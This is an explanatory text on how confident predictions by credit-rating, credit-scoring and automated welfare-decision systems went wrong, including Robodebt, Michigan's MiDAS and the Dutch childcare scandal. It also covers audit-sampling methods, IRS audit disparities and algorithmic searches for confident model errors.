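An uncertainty interval that held the correlation at one value would have been narrow, but an analyst who recalculated the ratings for a range of plausible default rates and correlations would have seen AAA ratings collapse. The analyst could have done this without knowing the true values, as long as they recognized that those values were uncertain.

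### Downgrades and what caused them

The ratings failed quickly. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those initially rated AAA, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited by Coval and colleagues. Of 30 AAA tranches in such deals that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were downgraded to "junk", or below investment grade. The Senate's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, records that on one day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

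These figures show that the agencies no longer believed their original estimates, but they do not measure how many bonds ultimately lost money. An AAA bond with a true ten-year default risk near 0.19% should rarely need such a downgrade within a year or two.

Statistical error was probably not the only cause. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is consistent with issuers shopping for the most favourable rating. Tranches rated only by S&P fared worse than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch. An agency paid by issuers has a reason to choose the more optimistic of two plausible correlations, and someone who sees only the final rating cannot easily tell that choice from an honest mistake.

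Rajan's team tested whether the rating agencies had recognised the growing danger. If they had, they should have demanded more protection for the AAA tranches of pools on which the old default model was most wrong. For loans from 2005 and 2006, the team found at most a weak relationship between the amount of protection and the size of the model's error. The agencies either did not know that lending had changed or ignored the change.

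### What backtests and stress tests caught

A backtest compares a model's earlier predictions with what happened later. A stress test estimates how much a portfolio would lose in a specified bad scenario, whether or not the records contain such a scenario. The table gives the earliest date each check could have produced its result, or the date someone reported it.

| Check | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
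| Placebo test on loans from 1999 and 2000 | Possible by the end of 2002 | Errors below 1 point |
| Backtest on loans from 2001 | Possible by the end of 2003 | Defaults 4 points above prediction |
| S&P's analysis of a larger set of loans | Early 2004 | The model in use underestimated some risks |
| Investment bank's stress test | August 2005 | Losses of 17% if house prices fell 5% |
| Market index for AAA subprime tranches | From July 2007 | A fall of about 45% in eight months |

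The academic backtest and placebo test date from 2009, too late to help. But Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, wrote in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that the agency had found a similar problem in time. S&P's 1996 model used about 250,000 loans, and its successor, introduced in late 2002 or early 2003, used about 650,000. By early 2004, a preliminary analysis of 2.8 million loans suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime mortgages and some "Alt-A" mortgages, a category between subprime and prime.

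S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005, and to Raiter's knowledge it never introduced the version based on the larger data set. He says management rejected his group's requests to fund that version in three successive budgets, although revenue from mortgage ratings had grown tenfold in a decade. The agency also did not re-rate old bonds when it changed the model. Senior managers feared that doing so would make ratings more volatile and might reduce revenue.

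Raiter was describing a dispute with his former employer, and his belief that the new model would have made the worst loans unprofitable is speculative. A model fitted to 2.8 million loans from years of rising prices would still have provided little evidence about a national fall in prices. But his dates fit the backtest, because the first 4-point error could have appeared by early 2004.

He also identifies a problem that neither kind of test would have caught. The banks gave S&P a data file describing each loan, but S&P did not check whether the information was true. It relied on the issuers' promise to buy back any loans with incorrect data. If an appraiser had overvalued a home, the loan-to-value ratio in the file was too low, and the model underestimated the risk of default. An auditor could have checked for this by revaluing a random sample of the homes.

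In early 2007, Moody's still believed that the American mortgage securities it had rated had sufficient credit protection, according to *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (Weill, 2010). Weill ran the agency's monitoring of American mortgage securities that year. S&P raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had already collapsed.

A backtest that counts defaults over two years will always detect errors late. Gerardi and colleagues counted defaults within 12 months, which halves the delay but misses borrowers who default later. Rajan and colleagues point out that adding more old data can also make predictions worse, because it mixes loans from periods when lenders behaved differently. They recommend extra caution while evidence about the new period accumulates, which is sensible but requires someone to notice that lenders' behaviour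 has changed. The growing share of loans that lenders sold was a visible sign of this change well before the defaults.

### Rejected applicants

Consumer lenders routinely lack outcome data, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants for a credit card have the same recorded characteristics. A bank approves 600, of whom 5% default, and rejects 400. If the rejected applicants would also have defaulted at a rate of 5%, the rate for the whole group is 5%. If they would have defaulted at twice that rate, the group's rate is 7%, and at four times that rate, it is 11%. The bank's own records are equally consistent with all three possibilities.

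Lenders use the term "reject inference" for their attempts to fill this gap. The simplest method gives extra weight to approved customers who resemble the rejected applicants. It works if the approval decision depended only on recorded information, but fails in the most important case, where a loan officer also relied on something that wasn't recorded. Another method assumes that rejected people default at some multiple of the usual rate. This is a useful sensitivity analysis, but the multiple has to come from outside the bank's data.

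A lender can also buy credit records that show how rejected applicants handled loans from other companies. These real outcomes are much better than an assumption, but they cover only the people whom another lender accepted, perhaps at a higher interest rate that made repayment harder.

The most reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the bank would normally reject. If 100 of the 400 people above receive a loan and 15 default, the estimated rate is 15%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The bank loses money on the defaults, but it can limit the losses by offering small loans. It also has to consider the harm to borrowers, since a default can damage their credit records for years. Even so, the experiment is far easier to justify than releasing defendants at random.

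Another difficulty is that a general credit score can be well calibrated for the outcome it predicts but less useful for the one a mortgage lender cares about. A FICO score ranks people by their chance of any negative credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, over the next two years, though a mortgage can last 30. It uses no information about income or assets. Rajan and colleagues cite research in which the score's ability to predict mortgage defaults fell by about 25% when the period of interest moved to three to five years after the loan.

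These limitations do not make scoring worse than a loan officer's judgement. Rajan and colleagues also cite a study of subprime car loans in which better use of hard information increased the lender's profits. The lender avoided the riskiest borrowers and offered better terms to the safest.

### Noise in scores for minority and low-income applicants

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants than for others. The main cause was that these applicants' credit files often contain few past loans or payments. Leaving race out of the models, or otherwise fitting them poorly to these groups, mattered much less.

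A noisy score can lead to unequal decisions without being biased. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a true default rate of 10%, and a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

| Invented groups | Detailed credit files | Thin credit files |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk predictions | 800 people at 4% | 500 people at 7% |
| Higher-risk predictions | 200 people at 34% | 500 people at 13% |
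| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Rejected people who would have repaid | 132 | 435 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the thin files contain too little information to separate safe borrowers from risky ones. The lender therefore rejects more than three times as many people who would have repaid.

This fault shows up in ordinary statistics, because the AUROC is lower for the second group and predictions for that group lie closer to the average. The models in an ensemble may also disagree more about people with thin files if the training data contain few similar cases. A lender who sees these signs can ask for more information, such as a history of rent payments, before deciding. In the care-management programme, by contrast, a more precise forecast of spending would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

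Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for every group would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged applicants. The estimate comes from an economic model of lending, so it depends on how lenders would respond to better information. The remedy also depends on recorded default being a fair measure of creditworthiness. If one group defaults more often because it pays higher interest rates, more detailed credit files will predict those defaults more precisely without showing who would have repaid on equal terms.

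## Automated benefit decisions overturned by appeals, auditors and courts

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a welfare agency may never learn whether someone it accused of claiming too much really owed the money. A wrongly accused person who pays or never answers leaves the same record as someone who did owe it. Australia and the American state of Michigan ran automated systems that turned a mismatch between two sets of records into a finding of debt or fraud, without indicating any uncertainty. In the Netherlands, a model only chose which childcare benefit applications to check, but the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Tribunals, auditors and courts exposed much of the error, often by examining evidence that the systems had never used.

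### How income averaging created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. Unemployment and student benefits depend on recipients' earnings in each fortnight, which they report to the welfare agency, Centrelink. The tax office holds income totals for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and compared the resulting average with the person's own reports. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and anyone who failed to do so received a debt.

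In a simplified example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Total income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
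| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Deanna Amato, whose test case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit for the second half. Her tax record and her reports were both correct. The whole debt came from the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

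These errors do not cancel out. Anyone whose income varies earns less than their average in some fortnights, so an honest report for those fortnights looks too low. People also tend to claim benefits when they are earning little, which is when the average is most likely to overstate their income.

Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later Royal Commission and describes the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, the share with stable income over a financial year ranged from less than 3% for youth payments to 5–10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their average by more than $200.

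### What an uncertainty estimate would have shown

The government already held years of fortnightly earnings reports, and an interval based on their variation could have flagged the problem here. It would have been very wide, and in the example it would probably have included the true income of zero. If officials suspected that those reports were false, they could have collected payslips from a few hundred people instead.

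An uncertainty interval based only on annual totals would have been useless. A second woman might earn $1,000 every fortnight all year and hide it during the half-year when she claims benefits. Her tax record and benefit reports would be identical to the first woman's, so no calculation from those records, including an ensemble's, could show which of them owes money.

A calibration plot could have been misleading, because it would have compared predictions of overpayment with records of whether the department had raised a debt. The department raised debts against people who did not reply, so each unanswered letter would have counted as a correct prediction.

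### Scale, court cases and compensation

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion (Robodebt amounts are in Australian dollars) from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals do not give an error rate, because the government cancelled every debt based on averaging, whether or not it was accurate. Some of the people did owe money, and the latest settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered.

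In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful, according to two Victoria Legal Aid accounts of the case, including *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019). The government later agreed to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 the court approved a further $112 million for a class action. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

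The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 orders with both sides' consent and approved up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered to claim.

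SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about $1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to about $1.4 billion. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the new payments from income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

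### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud, which requires intent as well as a wrong payment. Its computer system, MiDAS, made these findings without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, and some of the cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. One claimant, described by Northern Express, had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $300 one week and $100 the next, she would have reported $200 for each, and her report for the first week would have been $100 below her employer's figure. The system recorded this kind of mismatch as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

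Claimants who later sued also said that the agency sent questionnaires about such discrepancies, often to online accounts they no longer checked, and that the system treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent, because people who never saw it and people with something to hide both fail to reply.

The state reviewed the findings in stages.

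| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made entirely by computer, October 2013 to August 2015 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Flagged by computer with some staff involvement, results by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, results in August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 (70%) |

The figures come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The last group may overlap with the first two.

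The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives 93% as the whole system's error rate, but that figure applies only to the fully automated findings. Those 22,427 cases were not a random sample of the 53,633 that MiDAS had flagged in that period. Where staff had some involvement, the reversal rate was 47.5%, about half as high but still terrible for accusations of fraud. Staff judgement may have helped, or staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

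Michigan also used income averaging. In 72% of the reversed cases that involved staff, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over the quarter, so a person who lost a job halfway through would appear to have earned wages while claiming unemployment benefit.

MiDAS did not attach probabilities to its fraud findings. A model trained on its past findings could have produced them, but they would have been high for the same innocent mismatches. Comparing the findings with appeal results would have shown the problem. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that, according to Michigan's state auditor, appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time.

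### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch model had a more limited role. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. A high score meant closer scrutiny, but it did not determine the official's decision or how much a family had to repay.

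Officials and the law made the consequences ruinous. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authorities penalised families on mere suspicion. The tax authority also read the law as all-or-nothing, so parents who paid slightly less than their required share of the childcare cost could have to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and underpaid its share by €200 could owe €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

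A more accurate model would not have prevented such demands, because the family's application did contain an error. Some of the harm also predated the model. Politico describes a mother who received a demand in 2012 for benefits going back to 2008, and by most accounts the authority began using the model only in 2013.

The model did affect who faced this treatment. If officials had checked foreign applicants more often in the past, the model's training data would have had the same bias as arrest records from heavily policed areas, and a calibration plot could still have looked sound. Officials could not have used even a well-calibrated probability of inaccuracy to distinguish a parent who had lied from one who had made a mistake. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

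### Appeals as an audit

An appeal can work as an independent measure. The claimant brings payslips, bank statements or an employer's letter, and someone outside the original process compares them with the decision. But these checks cover only people who complain, so the share of appeals that succeed is not the share of decisions that are wrong. If e is the true error rate, and the wrongly and rightly accused appeal at rates a_w and a_r, a tribunal that always decides correctly will overturn

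e·a_w / [e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_r]

of the decisions it sees. With 10,000 accusations, of which 1,000 are wrong, 50 wrongly accused people might appeal (5%), along with 45 of the other 9,000 (0.5%). The tribunal overturns 53% of the cases, although only 10% of the accusations were wrong. If both groups had appealed at the same rate, the tribunal would have overturned 10% of the cases it saw, which matches the true error rate.

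Michigan's appeal results can be checked, which is rare, because the state eventually reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed. Appeals overturned 92% of fraud findings, compared with 70% in the later review. The gap is consistent with wrongly accused people appealing more often, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Estimating the overall error rate from appeals would have made it too high, but assuming that people who did not appeal accepted the decision would have missed about 44,000 cases.

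Many people could not have complained. The auditor found that in 2014 Michigan had not given people accused of fraud proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. According to Pedestrian.TV's *Victorian Woman's Robodebt Ruled Unlawful In Federal Court*, the government sent its letters to Amato's old address, so she learned of her debt only when it took $1,709.87 from her tax refund. Appeals also rarely reveal errors in the claimant's favour, since few people contest a payment that is too large. Auditing a random sample of cases avoids these biases because it doesn't depend on claimants to appeal.

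Appeals are better at showing why a decision was wrong than how many decisions were wrong. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that 431 Australian tribunal rulings did not accept debts based on averaging as accurate, while 114 found averaging appropriate. Even if each ruling concerned a different person, the 545 rulings covered only about one in 800 of the 433,000 people affected, so they are poor evidence of how many debts were false. But the department had used averaging for all of these people, so a single well-reasoned ruling against it cast doubt on every one of those debts.

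### Why early rulings changed so little

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that raising debts by averaging income was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the first ruling.

One reason is that the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its first-level decisions. The department could have appealed to the second level, where the rulings would have become public, but chose not to. Carney's decisions therefore helped the people who had appealed but left the method in place. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that a manager in the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her point about volume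 is reasonable, but hundreds of rulings questioning the same method should have been easy to notice.

Some officials also concealed what they knew. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues who were preparing that proposal. It found that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

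The Ombudsman's investigation shows how an outside inquiry can lose its independence. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, and the scheme resumed after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating lawfully. The Ombudsman was a separate institution, but its evidence about the scheme's legality came from the government departments under investigation.

In 2018, another tribunal ruling and an academic article by Carney prompted the government to seek outside legal advice. In a draft that August, the lawyers advised that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had requested the advice neither had it finalised nor acted on it. Amato's case, which Victoria Legal Aid brought in June 2019, was harder to ignore because it was in open court. In September, the government's most senior legal adviser warned that aspects of averaging did not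 comply with the law, and two months later the government conceded the case.

In Michigan, correcting old fraud cases took longer than ending the automated decisions. The agency said that trained staff had made all fraud decisions since August 2015, although a lawyer for claimants disputed this the following year. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the governor's office believed state law barred reviews of cases more than a year old. Representative Sander Levin replied that, according to the US Department of Labor, the limit did not apply to cases the state had mishandled under federal rules. The state finished its review in August 2017, two years after the automation ended, and claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

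Dutch parents, by contrast, could lose an appeal against a demand far out of proportion to their mistake, as long as the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule. New evidence about their payments would not have helped if they really had paid too little.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the new tribunal publish first-level rulings that reach important legal conclusions, and that the departments alert senior officials to them. It also recommended that agencies disclose the rules behind automated decisions and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit those decisions. These measures would make a ruling like Carney's much harder to ignore, but auditors would still need to check decisions about people who never appeal.

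### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam looked for errors in its system before putting it into full use. In 2021 the city began developing a model, later called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the developers trained it on historical data with 15 data points per application, and an employee checked its results. The developers also analysed the model for bias in advance.

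The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city revised the model after the first tests found bias. In a pilot on real applications, the revised version still had some biases, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot showed that the system was neither fair nor effective. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation in 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model and data from its use.

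A correction that works on old files can fail on new applicants, so the live pilot could reveal faults that the earlier test missed. An uncertainty estimate from the historical data would probably not have predicted such a failure unless the new applicants were visibly different. The pilot could also make the model seem more accurate than it is, because investigators will find more errors in flagged applications if they look harder at them. A city can reduce this effect by adding randomly chosen applications and not telling investigators which ones the model flagged.

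Robodebt also began as a pilot, in 2015, and the government then expanded it. A pilot judged by the number of debts it raised would have looked successful. Checking payslips from 100 of the people it flagged would probably have shown that few of them earned the same amount every fortnight.

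## How auditors search for errors among confident predictions

Robodebt's error would have shown up in a small sample, because it affected most of the people the system flagged. But many systematic errors affect only a small group, and a system's predictions for that group can be as confident as its predictions for everyone else. To find such errors, an auditor has to choose which cases to check and how many, and needs an independent measure of the target for each one.

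### How many cases a random audit needs

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If auditors check 60 confident predictions and find no errors, they can rule out an error rate above about 5%. If they check 300 and find none, they can rule out a rate above about 1%. A single error among the 60 would raise the upper bound from about 5% to about 8%.

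The bound applies to the average across all cases, so it can hide a group that the system always gets wrong. If that group makes up 2% of cases, 60 random draws contain about one member on average, and none about 30% of the time. To get 60 members of the group, an auditor needs about 3,000 random draws on average, or about 3,700 to be 95% sure.

Stratified sampling avoids most of this work by drawing a separate random sample from each group of interest. The auditor then needs only 60 checks for the small group instead of 3,000. But if there are 50 such groups and all matter equally, checking 60 cases in each still takes 3,000 checks. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of all cases. Stratified sampling also requires records of who belongs to which group.

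### Why reviewing doubtful cases is not enough

Many organisations ask staff to review the predictions a model is least sure about. The invented figures below show what this achieves.

| Invented system | Doubtful decisions | Confident decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 180 |
| Error rate | 30% | 2% |

Staff who review all the doubtful decisions will correct 300 of the 480 errors, which is a good use of their time, but they will not see the other 180. The review may even increase their trust in the system, because many of the doubtful decisions were wrong and nobody has counted the errors among the confident ones.

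Sampling only confident decisions helps only slightly here, because they make up 90% of the total. An auditor with time for 300 checks would find about five confident errors by sampling from all decisions, and six by sampling only from the confident ones. The benefit is much larger when confident decisions are rare. If a system confidently labels 500 of 10,000 claims as fraud, an auditor who samples from all claims needs about 1,200 draws to find 60 of the labeled ones, while an auditor with a list of those claims needs only 60.

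Auditors may need even fewer checks if they use both confidence and group membership to choose cases. If all 180 confident errors concern the same 200 people, ten checks within that group will find about nine errors, while sixty random checks of confident decisions would find about one.

### Comparing tax audits with a random sample

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random to learn how accurate returns are. These "research" audits examine a return almost line by line, whereas most ordinary "operational" audits are letters about one or two issues. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used research audits to study how the IRS selects taxpayers for operational audits. They had data on about 148 million returns for 2014, of which 780,627 received operational audits, and on 71,878 research audits from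 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G:

Pr(Black | F, S, G) ∝ Pr(F | Black) × Pr(S | Black) × Pr(G | Black) × Pr(Black)

They made the same calculation for non-Black taxpayers and rescaled the two results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That is probably false, but the estimates agreed fairly well with the race that voters in North Carolina had reported when they registered.

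The team then estimated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probability and takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers could match to North Carolina voter records, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

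The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The 95% interval around the lower estimate was only 0.81 to 0.82 points, so an analyst who reported it alone would have given a precise answer that could be half a point too low.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The researchers could not tell from operational audits alone whether this gap reflected real differences in unpaid tax, because those audits cover only the returns the IRS selected. Using the research audits, they compared claimants who had underreported their tax by similar amounts and found that the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

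They also used the research audits to simulate four other rules for choosing the same number of claimants. Two of the rules rank people by what a full audit found, which the IRS could not know in advance. The other two use a model's predictions.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
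| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The choice of what to predict reversed the gap. The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, which often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Such errors were more common on Black taxpayers' returns, possibly because the rules are harder to apply to unmarried parents. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

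A probability attached to each risk score would not have revealed this, because it would have described only the chance of an overclaimed credit. It could have been well calibrated for that outcome and still given no information about hidden business income. As with the care-management score, the important evidence came from measuring a different outcome.

The IRS had reasons to focus on improper credits. The federal government treats them as a priority, and auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Selecting by total underreported tax would raise the cost of these audits almost tenfold, though the researchers estimate the additional tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. The choice of outcome does not explain the whole gap. The rule based on predicted credits produced a larger gap than the rule with perfect knowledge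 of credits, which suggests that prediction errors also fell more heavily on Black taxpayers.

Random audits are imperfect because even an intensive audit can miss hidden income, although this seems to be a problem mainly among the very rich. Operational audits have a more serious weakness. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letter, the IRS usually disallows the credit, so failing to respond is treated as a finding against the person, as in Michigan's fraud cases. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to respond is more common among Black taxpayers and does not necessarily mean that the claim was wrong.

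### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Random audits require checking a very large number of cases when the error is rare and nobody knows which group to sample. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that finds hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind of page, an auditor has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hate speech page that it passed as harmless. Sampling only the pages that it passed reduces this to about 19,000.

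The researchers instead paid members of the public to search for pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, received one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. Trusted reviewers decided whether the classifier was wrong.

The first design failed because workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately, but workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hate speech, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The team therefore created separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid workers in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

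In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier. Reviewers found errors in 9% of a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, a classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the random samples were near misses.

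The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because workers could see the classifier's answer and discard unsuccessful pages before submitting any. The 27% is therefore not an error rate, and it does not show how many pages workers had to look at. The evidence that the errors were systematic is stronger, because a new model trained on some of the pages workers found could classify the others fairly accurately. That would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated.

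This kind of search works when an ordinary person can recognise the right answer. Anyone can read a web page and tell that it is hateful, but a worker shown an insurance record could not have known that a patient was sicker than her spending implied. Workers also need some idea of where to look. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method in which workers see a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and try to find exceptions to it.

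### Searching with an algorithm

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that automatically chooses which cases to check for "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence. The method needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, so an auditor can use it on a commercial product without seeing how the product works.

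The algorithm first collects the cases that the model confidently assigned to a class where mistakes are costly. It divides them into groups with similar characteristics and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then asks a human expert to check one case from each group. After that, it repeatedly chooses the group i with the highest value of

ū(i) + b(i)

where ū(i) is the average reward from that group so far, and b(i) is a bonus that is larger for groups it has sampled less. Finding an error earns a reward, minus a charge for the expert's time. The algorithm therefore returns to groups where it has found errors, but still occasionally tries the others.

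In one test, researchers trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The classifier learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled pale dogs as cats. The search soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and spent less time on white cats, which the classifier usually got right. The search collected more reward than random sampling or checking the least confident cases in the set.

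The test favoured the method in some ways. The researchers counted a prediction as confident if its score was above 65%, which many users would consider doubtful. They also allowed the algorithm to check 20% of the cases, or 1,800 of the 9,000 confident decisions in the earlier example. And they created the fault themselves by removing certain animals from the training data, so the errors formed clear groups. The method does no better than a blind search unless errors cluster and the available data can describe the clusters.

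Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, identified another weakness. The algorithm earns as much for a near-copy of an earlier error as for a new kind, so it tends to keep finding the same one. On a similar set of pet photographs, most of the first five errors from an ideal version of this strategy were tabby cats near a cage. They proposed a different measure of success:

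U = Σ c(x) × max sim(x, q)

The sum covers all the confident cases x, c(x) is the model's confidence, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and the closest error q found so far. An error in an unexplored area adds a lot to U, while a second photograph of a caged tabby adds almost nothing. By this measure, the new algorithm did 24% to 46% better than the earlier one on four datasets, partly because the earlier algorithm had a different goal. The earlier algorithm even did worse by this measure than checking the least confident cases in the set.

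Both algorithms depend on the expert's answers. If the expert looks up the recorded label, neither algorithm will reveal that the label is biased. An expert checking the care-management score would have needed patients' medical records, not their later costs.

A targeted search also cannot estimate how common an error is, because it is aimed at cases where errors are likely. An auditor can use it to find a suspicious group, then estimate that group's error rate by checking 60 new, randomly chosen members. Including the cases that first raised suspicion would make the rate look too high.

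### Independent challenge inside banks

Finding an error is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it, as analysts at Standard & Poor's discovered when management declined to pay for a better mortgage model. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which gives guidance on this problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

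The central principle of the OCC's (2011) guidance for banks was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Validators should generally not have developed or used the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They needed the expertise to criticise it and explicit authority to challenge its developers. Banks were to restrict or reject a model with serious faults, and to review every model at least once a year.

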